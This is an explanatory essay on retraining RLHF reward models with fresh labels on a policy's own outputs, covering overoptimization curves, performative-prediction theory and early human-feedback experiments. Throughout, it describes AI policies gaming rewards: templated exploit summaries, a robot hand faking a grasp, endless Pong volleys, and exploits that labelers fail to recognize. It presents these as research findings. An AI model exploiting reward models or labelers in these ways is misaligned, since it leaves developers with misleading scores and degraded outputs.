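# Retraining reward models on a policy's own outputs to stop reward exploitation

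## Reward models, exploits and the retraining loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model when nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People compare the model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences as a score. The language model then trains to raise that score. Because the reward model's predictions are imperfect, long training against them tends to produce bad outputs that score well.

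*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a page of such outputs. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts and deliberately over-optimized some of them to learn how far they could optimize against an early reward model. For a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???", then included some profanity and ended in "pls". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend followed much the same template, including the three question marks and a misspelling of "thought". Human raters liked the summaries better after light training, but liked them less and less as training continued, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters'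 preferences.

The common fix is to have raters judge the policy's new outputs, retrain the reward model on those judgments, and continue training the policy. This should work on the gymnastics summary, since anyone can see what is wrong with it. But other bad outputs look fine to raters, so relabeling may remove only the exploitation that raters can see.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

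RLHF trains a language model, called the policy, that developers have usually already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The starting policy writes two outputs, y₀ and y₁, for the same prompt x. A labeler, which can be a person or a model, picks the better one, and these choices supply the training labels. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons.

The reward model, written R̂, is typically a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a word. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the labeler's picks:

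P(y₀ preferred to y₁ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(x, y₁) − R̂(x, y₀)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts R̂ to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability the formula gives to the labeler's choice. This loss is 0.05 when p = 95% and about 3 when p = 5%, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The formula uses only differences in score, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

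Policy optimization comes next. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization, makes many small updates to the policy that raise the average of

R̂(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy assigns to the output, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the second term, which is a penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. If training has made an output 1,000 times more likely, the penalty for that output is 6.9β. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

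The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike. In the notation above, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(R̂(x, y)/β), a known closed form that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses in its experiments. If R̂ overrates one output by 1 point and β is 0.2, this policy produces that output about 150 times as often, relative to the alternatives, as it would under an accurate score. Raising β shrinks this factor, but it also weakens the policy's preference for outputs that really are better, by the same rule.

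### Three rewards and two kinds of exploit

To say what relabeling can fix, it helps to separate three quantities that the word "reward" often covers. The true reward R* is how good an output is by the standard the developers care about. The labeler's verdict H is the score the labeler would give the output if shown it. R̂ is the reward model's prediction of H. Put on a common scale, they satisfy

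R̂ − R* = (R̂ − H) + (H − R*)

An exploit is an output, or a kind of output, for which R̂ is well above R*. The gymnastics summary is a recognized exploit. R̂ is high, but a labeler who sees the summary marks it down, so the whole error is in the first bracket. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites an unrecognized exploit from a 2017 experiment, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. R̂ and H were both high and R* was low, so the error is in the second bracket.

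Fresh labels are fresh measurements of H. They can shrink the first bracket. They cannot shrink the second, however many the developers buy.

### Overoptimization, as Gao and colleagues measured it

By 2022 several groups had noticed overoptimization, in which training past some point makes the true reward fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. Nobody had measured it carefully, because tracking the true reward through a whole training run takes an enormous number of human labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the small models while tracking the gold score.

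They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that R̂ scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score measured from the starting policy, the curves that fit were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

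The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone by twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n curve has passed one real test of prediction. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

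Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the reward model's failures on outputs unlike its training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More labels also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Surprisingly, the KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. In a similar simulation with noisy labels, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were able to eliminate overoptimization of a single reward model with the penalty alone, but this required β = 0.2 and considerably reduced performance.

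These models are old and small, so the constants should not be expected to hold for other models, but the shape of the curve has held in later work. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences stand in for the gold score. Aouad and colleagues revisited the effect of data size, which Gao and colleagues had not fully settled. Using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy.

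Because of that logarithm, once labels are the bottleneck, doubling the gain means raising M to roughly the fourth power. But every comparison in the experiment came from the starting policy. The paper leaves to future work the case where developers choose new comparisons as training proceeds, as they do in the retraining loop.

### The retraining loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set the loop out as an algorithm, which they go on to simulate for four rounds with a gold model as labeler. In outline:

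1. Sample pairs of outputs from the current policy. These are on-policy samples.
2. Have the labeler pick the better output in each pair.
3. Combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discard the earlier ones.
4. Retrain the reward model on the resulting dataset.
5. Optimize the policy against the new reward model, starting from the original policy, from the latest one, or from a blend.
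6. Return to step 1 with the policy that comes out.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes another version, in which the dataset simply accumulates. Practice is messier than either description. Stiennon and colleagues kept changing their data collection and training procedures as the labels came in. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely go through RLHF only once, and developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. This is expensive, as the summarization dataset alone took thousands of labeler hours.

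The case for retraining starts with the first reward model's data, which came from an untrained policy. That policy writes mostly mediocre outputs, so R̂ learns to rank mediocre outputs. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better within the training data, R̂ can learn that longer is better without limit, and no comparison in the dataset contradicts it. Policy optimization then pushes toward very long answers. More generally, optimization selects outputs with high R̂, and these may be good or may be overrated by R̂. Stronger optimization selects more of the overrated ones.

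Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models were less calibrated at higher scores, where the predicted probabilities matched people's actual choices less well. To fix this, they proposed collecting labels on the trained policy's own outputs, hypothesizing that these would provide more of the high-scoring examples that the reward model had seen too few of.

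Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a new label can either lower or raise an exploit's score. Suppose R̂ scores an exploit 3 points above an ordinary answer to the same prompt, which implies a 95% chance that the labeler picks the exploit. If the labeler picks the ordinary answer, the loss on that pair is about 3, and training pushes the exploit's score down hard. If the labeler picks the exploit, the loss is 0.05, and training pushes its score up slightly. The same update therefore lowers the scores of exploits the labeler recognizes and reinforces those the labeler misses. At best, repeated rounds bring R̂ into line with H on the outputs that the policy produces.

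Retraining can fail to correct even a recognized exploit when nearly every output has the same flaw. Both outputs in a pair then usually have it, so the labeler's choice between them gives the reward model no information about the flaw. Stiennon and colleagues also drew summaries from the initial policy, human writers and simple baselines, which had the side effect of keeping clean outputs in the comparisons. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) models the loop as a game because the current policy generates the data that trains the next reward model.

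Gao and colleagues did estimate how much the loop should help, on paper. Split a run of total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model every time. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The loop adds b·d·log k and leaves the a term unchanged. Retraining repairs part of the damage done when the policy moves away from the training data, but it doesn't fix errors that were already present within that data. Taken literally, the formula also makes the highest reachable gain proportional to k, so ten rounds would yield ten times the gain of one. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds get short enough. The formula also depends on their set-up, in which the labeler's judgments are correct by definition. They name the mismatch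 between labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their work.

### What makes a labeler weaker

Here, a weaker labeler is one whose H is further from R*. Random errors are the milder kind because they partly cancel over many comparisons. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%, and imitated it by flipping a quarter of their simulated labels. Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of their labels, and the gain still grew with the data in much the same way. When labelers approve an exploit every time, their errors don't cancel, and more labels only reinforce the error in R̂.

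Labelers can consistently approve poor outputs because they lack skill. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier summarization project, labelers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This gap was probably due partly to skill and partly to unclear instructions. The researchers responded with detailed guidance, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Afterward, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This kind of training requires someone who can already do the task better than the labeler.

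A skilled labeler may still miss errors for lack of time. Stiennon and colleagues remark that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to catch by reading the article, but a labeler with thirty seconds per comparison will not read it and will let a fluent, false summary pass.

A labeler may also lack information, which skill and patience do little to fix. Whoever judged the robotic hand by how its grip looked couldn't tell whether it was actually holding the object. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case, in which deployed models kept using goblins and gremlins as metaphors. The company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. OpenAI does not specify whether that reward came from a model trained on preferences, so the parallel is loose. But it notes that a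 single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The problem was the repetition across thousands of answers, so a labeler grading one answer at a time would have had little reason to object.

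## What repeated retraining can converge to

Even with unlimited labels, a reward model that fits them closely, and an optimizer that always finds the highest-scoring policy, retraining closes only the prediction gap, R̂ − H. It doesn't change the labeler gap, H − R*, so the loop can at best produce a policy optimized for the labeler's verdict.

Retraining closes even the prediction gap only on some outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyzes a single round with unlimited labels and unlimited policy training. A reward model too simple to match H everywhere learns the best fit on the labeled outputs, which come from the starting policy. That fit may not be the best one on the trained policy's outputs, so the round can miss the best policy for H even with unlimited data. Retraining fits the reward model to the current policy's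 outputs, but a model with limited capacity may lose accuracy on others.

A short argument bounds what the labeler gap can cost. Write J(π; X) for the average of a reward X over the outputs of policy π, minus β times the KL divergence. Let π* be the policy that maximizes J for the true reward and π_H the one that maximizes it for the labeler's verdict. By definition π_H does at least as well as π* when H is the reward, and it follows that

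J(π*; R*) − J(π_H; R*) ≤ average over π* of (R* − H) + average over π_H of (H − R*)

The loss is at most the amount by which the labeler undervalues the ideal policy's outputs plus the amount by which the labeler overvalues the trained policy's. Overvaluing is the bigger worry, because training selects for outputs with high H. A labeler who wrongly approves one output in a hundred from the starting policy may wrongly approve most of what the trained policy writes.

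### A worked example

In this example, a prompt has five possible outputs: one good answer, three recognized exploits (A, B and C) and one unrecognized exploit. The starting policy gives the good answer 90% of the time. The first reward model scores the good answer correctly and overrates all four exploits. If the policy can represent any distribution over outputs, optimization takes it to π ∝ π₀ · exp(R̂/β). With β = 0.05, the outputs have the following shares.

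| Output | Starting share | R* | First R̂ | H | Share after first training | Share after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.6% | 62.2% |
| Exploit A | 3% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 61.6% | about 0 |
| Exploit B | 3% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 22.7% | about 0 |
| Exploit C | 3% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.3% | about 0 |
| Unrecognized exploit | 1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8% | 37.8% |

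Training against the first reward model lowers the average true reward from 0.64 to 0.13 while raising the average reward-model score to 0.96. The labeler then sees samples from this policy and marks exploits A, B and C down to 0.1. The retrained reward model matches H on all five outputs, and the next policy, again trained from the starting policy, almost never produces the three recognized exploits. The average true reward rises to 0.47.

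That is much better than 0.13 but still worse than no training at all. The unrecognized exploit has gone from 1% of outputs to 3% and then to 38%. Relabeling left its score at 0.9, but its share rose to 38% because exploits A, B and C, which had made up 93% of the policy's output, disappeared. The shares of the good answer and the unrecognized exploit then both grew by the same factor, about 13.6.

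Further rounds change nothing because the labeler gives every output the score that the reward model already predicts, so retraining produces the same reward model and the same policy. The prediction gap is zero, but the labeler gap on the unrecognized exploit is as large as when training began. If the labeler had recognized that exploit too, true reward would have settled near 0.70.

If the developers evaluated this policy with the same labeler, they could reasonably conclude that they had hit a problem, fixed it and improved on the starting policy. The labeler's average verdict is 0.65 for the starting policy, 0.15 after the first training and 0.78 after relabeling.

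Lowering β, which makes optimization stronger, makes the final state worse. These are the resting points of the loop at four values of β, after relabeling has brought R̂ into line with H:

| β | Unrecognized exploit's share | Average labeler's verdict | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 38% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 0.025 | 97% | 0.89 | 0.12 |

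This is overoptimization again, with the labeler in place of the reward model. Mild optimization helps because it removes the recognized exploits before the unrecognized one has grown much. With stronger optimization, the labeler's verdict keeps rising while the true reward falls. The ratio of the unrecognized exploit to the good answer is (0.01/0.90) · exp(0.2/β), so the exploit takes over half the output once β drops below about 0.044. A rarer exploit needs stronger optimization to take over, but the required strength, 1/β, grows only logarithmically with rarity. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer would lower the threshold to about 0.022.

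The claim that further rounds are harmless also depends on the KL penalty always using the original policy as its reference. In one design that Wolf and colleagues tested, each round starts from a blend of earlier policies, and the penalty uses that blend as its reference. If the example used the latest policy as its reference every time, each round would multiply the ratio by exp(0.2/β) again. At β = 0.05, the exploit would then reach 97% after the first relabeled round and exceed 99.9% after the next, even though the reward model would have stopped changing.

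The figures in this example illustrate the mechanism. A real policy has many more than five possible outputs, and nobody knows the values of H − R* for exploits it has yet to find. The example does suggest that whether retraining "works" is too coarse a question, since here retraining removes three exploits completely and promotes a fourth.

### Cycling between exploits

The example converged quickly partly because the reward model kept everything it had learned. A loop that discards old labels can continue to fail even when the labeler recognizes every exploit.

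Suppose a policy initially gives a good answer 90% of the time and each of two recognized exploits, A and B, 5% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, as before, and H equals R* throughout. Each round, the developers retrain the reward model from scratch, using only labels on the latest policy's outputs. The reward model gives any exploit missing from those labels a score of 1.0, perhaps because it extrapolates from a harmless pattern, as in the length example.

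- Say the current policy mostly produces A. The labeler marks A down to 0.1. The data contain no B, so B scores 1.0.
- At β = 0.05, the next policy produces B 96% of the time. A's share falls to about one output in 70 million, so A will not turn up in any realistic sample.
- The labeler marks B down to 0.1. The new reward model has no labels on A, and A scores 1.0 again.
- The next policy produces A 96% of the time, and the sequence repeats.

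True reward stays at 0.13 in every round, even with a perfect labeler and fresh on-policy samples. Each round looks like progress because the labeler catches the exploit and the new policy abandons it. If the developers keep the labels on exploit A when they add labels on exploit B, the reward model scores both at 0.1 and true reward rises to 0.70 in the next round.

Keeping old data is the obvious remedy, and it worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) adds theoretical support by proving that retraining on data from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. But a full archive won't solve the problem if the reward model is too simple to give both exploits low scores at once, or if the policy keeps finding new exploits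 instead of returning to old ones, in which case the loop runs for a long time without cycling.

### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of this kind of loop, developed outside language model research. It studies predictions that influence what they predict. In its opening example, a bank estimates a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk. The bank can retrain its model on the new outcomes, but the retrained model will lead to different interest rates, which will change the outcomes again.

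Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using that model. Retraining picks

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its own deployment gives back the same model. Wolf and colleagues apply this framework to RLHF, with θ as the reward model's parameters and D(θ) as the distribution of outputs from a policy optimized against that reward model. At a stable point, retraining on labeled outputs from that policy leaves the reward model unchanged.

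Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining must reach such a point. It uses three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If the parameters change by a distance of 1, D(θ) changes by at most ε, where the distance between distributions is the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other.
- γ, the strong convexity, is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.
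- L, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. (The original paper writes β for this constant, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/L

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least about a thousandfold. A sharply curved loss limits how far a shift in the data can move the solution, and retraining converges if the shift is too small to move it far.

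Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the conditions can be dropped. In one counterexample, the model is a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least ½ and 1 otherwise. No stable point exists, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Another counterexample uses a loss with no curvature. It has a stable point at 0, but retraining from anywhere else alternates between 1 and −1, no matter how weakly the data respond to the model.

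They then simulated a credit-scoring system on 18,357 records. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, in response to the current classifier. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, and failed to converge when they responded strongly. A variant that took one small gradient step per round also converged when responses were weak, even though no setting in the experiment met its version of the condition. So a loop that violates the condition may still converge, but it is not guaranteed to.

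In the worked example, the reward model could match H on every output at once, and the labeler saw every output. The best reward model was therefore the same whatever the policy produced, and retraining found it in one round however sensitive the policy was. The condition matters when the best fit depends on which outputs the policy produces. This can happen when the reward model has limited capacity, the developers discard old labels, or the samples miss part of the output space.

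### A stable point can be a bad one

When the bank's retraining converges, the resulting model is often close to the best possible one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data, every stable model lies within a fixed distance of the model with the lowest loss on the data that results from its own use. This distance is smaller when the data is less sensitive to changes in the model.

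The stable model and the model with the lowest loss are still different. In another example from the paper, a model predicts the flips of a biased coin, and its predictions affect the coin's bias. With a base bias μ and a sensitivity ε, the stable model predicts a bias of μ/(1 − ε), while the model with the lowest loss predicts μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, those are 0.25 and 0.33. The stable model correctly predicts the bias that results from its own predictions. The lowest-loss model overstates the bias, which makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Retraining won't find the lowest-loss model, because each round treats the current data as given.

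Repeated retraining can even converge to the model with the highest possible loss on its own data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem where that model is the only stable point for ε between γ/(2L) and γ/L, and the convergence condition holds throughout that range.

A more basic problem for RLHF is that the loss in this theory is the reward model's error in predicting the labeler's verdicts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy's outputs are good. In the worked example, the final reward model is stable and predicts every verdict exactly, so no reward model could have a lower prediction error. But the policy it produces at β = 0.025 outputs an exploit 97% of the time.

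A stable reward model can also be wrong about H itself in a way that on-policy samples never reveal. For example, suppose a starting policy gives an ordinary good answer 99.9% of the time and an excellent one 0.1% of the time. The labeler would correctly score them 0.7 and 1.0, but the reward model scores the excellent answer at 0.1 because it looks unusual. At β = 0.05, training practically eliminates the excellent answer, so the labeler never sees it and every new label agrees with the reward model. True reward stays at 0.70. With accurate scores, the excellent answer would have reached 29% of outputs and raised the average to 0.79.

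Retraining on the policy's own outputs corrects R̂ better where it overrates outputs than where it underrates them, because the policy learns to produce the overrated outputs and the labeler rarely sees the others. Developers can reduce this imbalance by deliberately sampling outputs the policy wouldn't usually produce. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyzes a version of the loop that does this. It adds a second policy, chosen to produce outputs about which the reward estimate is most uncertain, and the labeler compares its outputs with the main policy's. Under the paper's assumptions, the total shortfall over T rounds from the best policy for H, the reward that generates the labels, grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Exploration can therefore bring the loop to the optimum for H, but it doesn't close the gap between H and what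 the developers want.

### Why strong optimization strains the condition

Whether the condition ε < γ/L holds in RLHF depends heavily on β. Suppose a policy chooses between two outputs and produces one of them with probability p. Under the closed form, slightly raising that output's score changes p at a rate of p(1 − p)/β, which is largest at p = ½, where it equals 1/(4β). At β = 0.05, a score change of 0.01 can therefore shift about 5% of the policy's outputs, and halving β to 0.025 doubles this to about 10%. As β goes to zero, the policy approaches one that always picks the higher-scoring output, so a tiny score change near a tie can switch all of its outputs, much as in the counterexample that alternates between 0 and 1.

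Wolf and colleagues conclude that RLHF generally fails the sensitivity condition, since a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the optimal policy. This seems right in practice, though with a KL penalty the sensitivity is a matter of degree. Their experiments used β = 0.0001. At that setting, a score change of 0.001 would change the relative odds of two outputs about 22,000-fold if the policy were trained to its optimum. Real training runs stop well before that optimum, so their effective sensitivity is lower, but nobody has measured by how much.

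Work on related problems suggests the same. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimizing a misspecified reward can make a language model's policy jump discontinuously to a different style of behavior. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies people who change their features to get a better decision from a classifier. If they respond perfectly, their collective behavior jumps when the classifier changes slightly. Mixing in any fraction of people who respond imperfectly then eliminates the desirable stable points, but adding noise to everyone's response makes stable points robust again. A KL penalty smooths a policy in a similar way, which is a reason to keep β fairly high that doesn't depend on the quality of any single reward model.

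Low curvature can also keep the condition from holding. The second derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference is p(1 − p), where p is now the predicted probability of the labeler's choice. This derivative is 0.25 when the two outputs have equal scores and about 0.045 when one leads by 3 points. As the reward model becomes confident, the loss flattens and γ shrinks, which makes the condition harder to satisfy just when optimization is increasing ε. Perdomo and colleagues addressed this in their credit simulation by adding a penalty on large parameters, which guarantees some curvature.

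The theory also assumes a loss that is convex in the parameters, which a neural network's loss is not. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by defining sensitivity in terms of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. But *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still describes the standard convergence results as requiring a sensitivity that is small relative to the curvature of the loss. Nobody can currently check this in advance for a large reward model and a heavily optimized policy, so the practical way to find out whether the retraining loop converges is to run it.

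### The case for the loop

People who take reward exploitation seriously have also given good theoretical reasons to expect retraining to work, even though it has sounded rather fragile so far.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the objective, which an AI system then optimizes under a resource constraint. They prove that if any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attributes can fall far enough, then optimizing any fixed incomplete objective eventually lowers the designer's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes.

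Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimizer ends with those two at about 7.1 and the others at 0, for a total of about 14.1. If revenue and engagement start out low, optimizing the same objective raises utility at first and lowers it only after those two exceed the other attributes.

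That suggests replacing the objective before the harm begins. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer inspects the world at regular intervals and sends a new objective each time. Each objective includes the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. They call this quantity sensitivity, and it is different from the ε above. In the recommender, the most sensitive attributes are the scarcest ones. Within some neighborhood of the current state, gains on the new objective are then guaranteed to increase utility. The system eventually leaves that neighborhood, but the designer can update the objective again. Repeated updates improve utility until the highest sensitivities are about equal.

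The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly relative to the interval between updates and never wastes resources, meaning it lowers an attribute omitted from the objective only to raise an included one. If the system might waste resources, the designer gets the best worst-case outcome by switching it off immediately. If the system meets both conditions and can also leave omitted attributes untouched, updating the objective leads to the optimum.

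This is an argument for retraining over a fixed reward model, since it shows that a series of incomplete objectives can succeed even when each would fail on its own. But the designer in the model sees the complete state of the world and knows how much each attribute matters in that state. In the notation used here, H = R*, and the only fault is that R̂ omits some attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work. If the recommender's designer could not see community well-being falling, they would have no reason to include community well-being in the next objective.

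*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) makes a more general argument about situations where no small number of decisions matters much and people care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. New kinds of input will make the system behave badly for a while, but retraining on what actually happened then corrects it, so nobody has to anticipate the failures. Because each decision matters little, the bad periods do little harm in total. On this view, the first round of the worked example, with its true reward of 0.13, would be tolerable.

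He makes this precise with a bound. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before new data affect the model, and T the total number of decisions. The target is a total loss, relative to a well-aligned model, of order

ρ · k · √T

Since this bound grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision goes to zero as T grows. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the constant that the notation hides, the bound over 10,000 decisions is 10,000, or 1 per decision, which is no guarantee. Over 100 million decisions it is 1 million, or 0.01 per decision.

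Online gradient descent provably meets a bound of this kind when the loss is convex. For neural networks, Christiano offers a heuristic argument. If gradient descent can't find the best model, that hurts the aligned and misaligned models alike, and a satisfactory alignment method has to make the aligned model about as easy to find as the misaligned one anyway. He writes that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, and that he would revise his view if others weren't. This argument is weaker than a theorem, and the cycling example shows one way a badly designed loop can fail. Still, there is decent reason to expect the behavior he describes from a loop that keeps its data and updates often.

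The argument assumes, as Christiano says explicitly, that the training signal is an unbiased estimate of how good each decision really is. He proposed the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, which he regards as the hard part that remains. If the labeler fails to recognize an exploit, the mathematics still holds, but retraining converges to the best model for H. At β = 0.05, the policy in the worked example then loses about 0.23 per output compared with one whose labeler recognizes everything. The total loss is proportional to T, reaching about 227,000 over a million outputs, and more retraining does not reduce it.

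Such a loss can also do harm when stakes are low. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that every large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He argues that AI systems could still do great damage there if people cannot understand what the pieces are doing.

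## Fresh human labels in games, summaries and chat assistants

The low-stakes argument holds only if the labels are right on average. Whether people can supply such labels depends a good deal on what they are asked to judge. In early experiments, human labelers judged material ranging from two-second clips of video games to open-ended conversation.

### Games and simulated robots, 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play seven Atari games and control eight simulated robots without access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. Meanwhile, the policy kept playing and the reward model kept training on the latest comparisons, so retraining was continuous instead of in rounds.

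Labeling was heaviest at the start. In the Atari games, the contractors first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy. The labeling rate then fell to half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. Each run used about 5,500 comparisons, which took roughly five hours of human time. The robot tasks used only 700 comparisons.

The researchers also tried removing the loop, so that the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training. The labels came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. This made the labeler gap, H − R*, zero by construction, so any failure had to come from the reward model's predictions. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

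Christiano and colleagues explain that a reward model trained this way captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player presumably misses the ball constantly and almost never wins a point, so its clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little about winning. When the same kind of labeler kept supplying labels during training, 3,300 comparisons were enough to bring the policy close to the level of one trained on the real score. The experiment is small, with three runs per game, but it clearly shows what retraining fixes.

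The endless volley also shows that labelers can help correct an exploit without recognizing it. A two-second clip of the volley looks like ordinary play, so no labeler could tell that it was endless. Labelers prefer the other clip only when it shows a winning shot, so the correction works only if the policy sometimes wins a point.

The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough weight. By the end of a run, it had dropped nearly half of the contractors' labels. Dropping old labels caused the cycling in the earlier example, but the Atari policies still learned a good deal on most games.

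Human labels mostly worked slightly less well than the program's labels. The contractors had instructions for each game and had to play it for five minutes before judging, and most of the games are easy to judge. But with human labels the policy never got past the first level of Q*bert, and the researchers suspect that short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the real score because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and a policy exploring at random rarely completes a pass.

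In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nine games and added expert demonstrations. They still reported some reward hacking.

### Summarizers that learned to copy, 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Workers for Scale AI, a data-labeling company, saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The researchers compared offline collection, where workers labeled only the starting policy's outputs, with online collection, where they kept labeling the policy's outputs as it changed. In the online runs, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each from scratch on all the labels so far.

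The refresh made no difference on two easy tasks, in which the policy had to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels, the online and offline versions performed equally well.

For summaries, however, labelers preferred the online model's output to the offline model's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles when each model was trained on 60,000 labels. (Those figures come from the paper's results table. Its introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The results are very noisy, as the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Still, the advantage appears on both datasets, and the researchers concluded that they needed online collection to get their best results on summaries.

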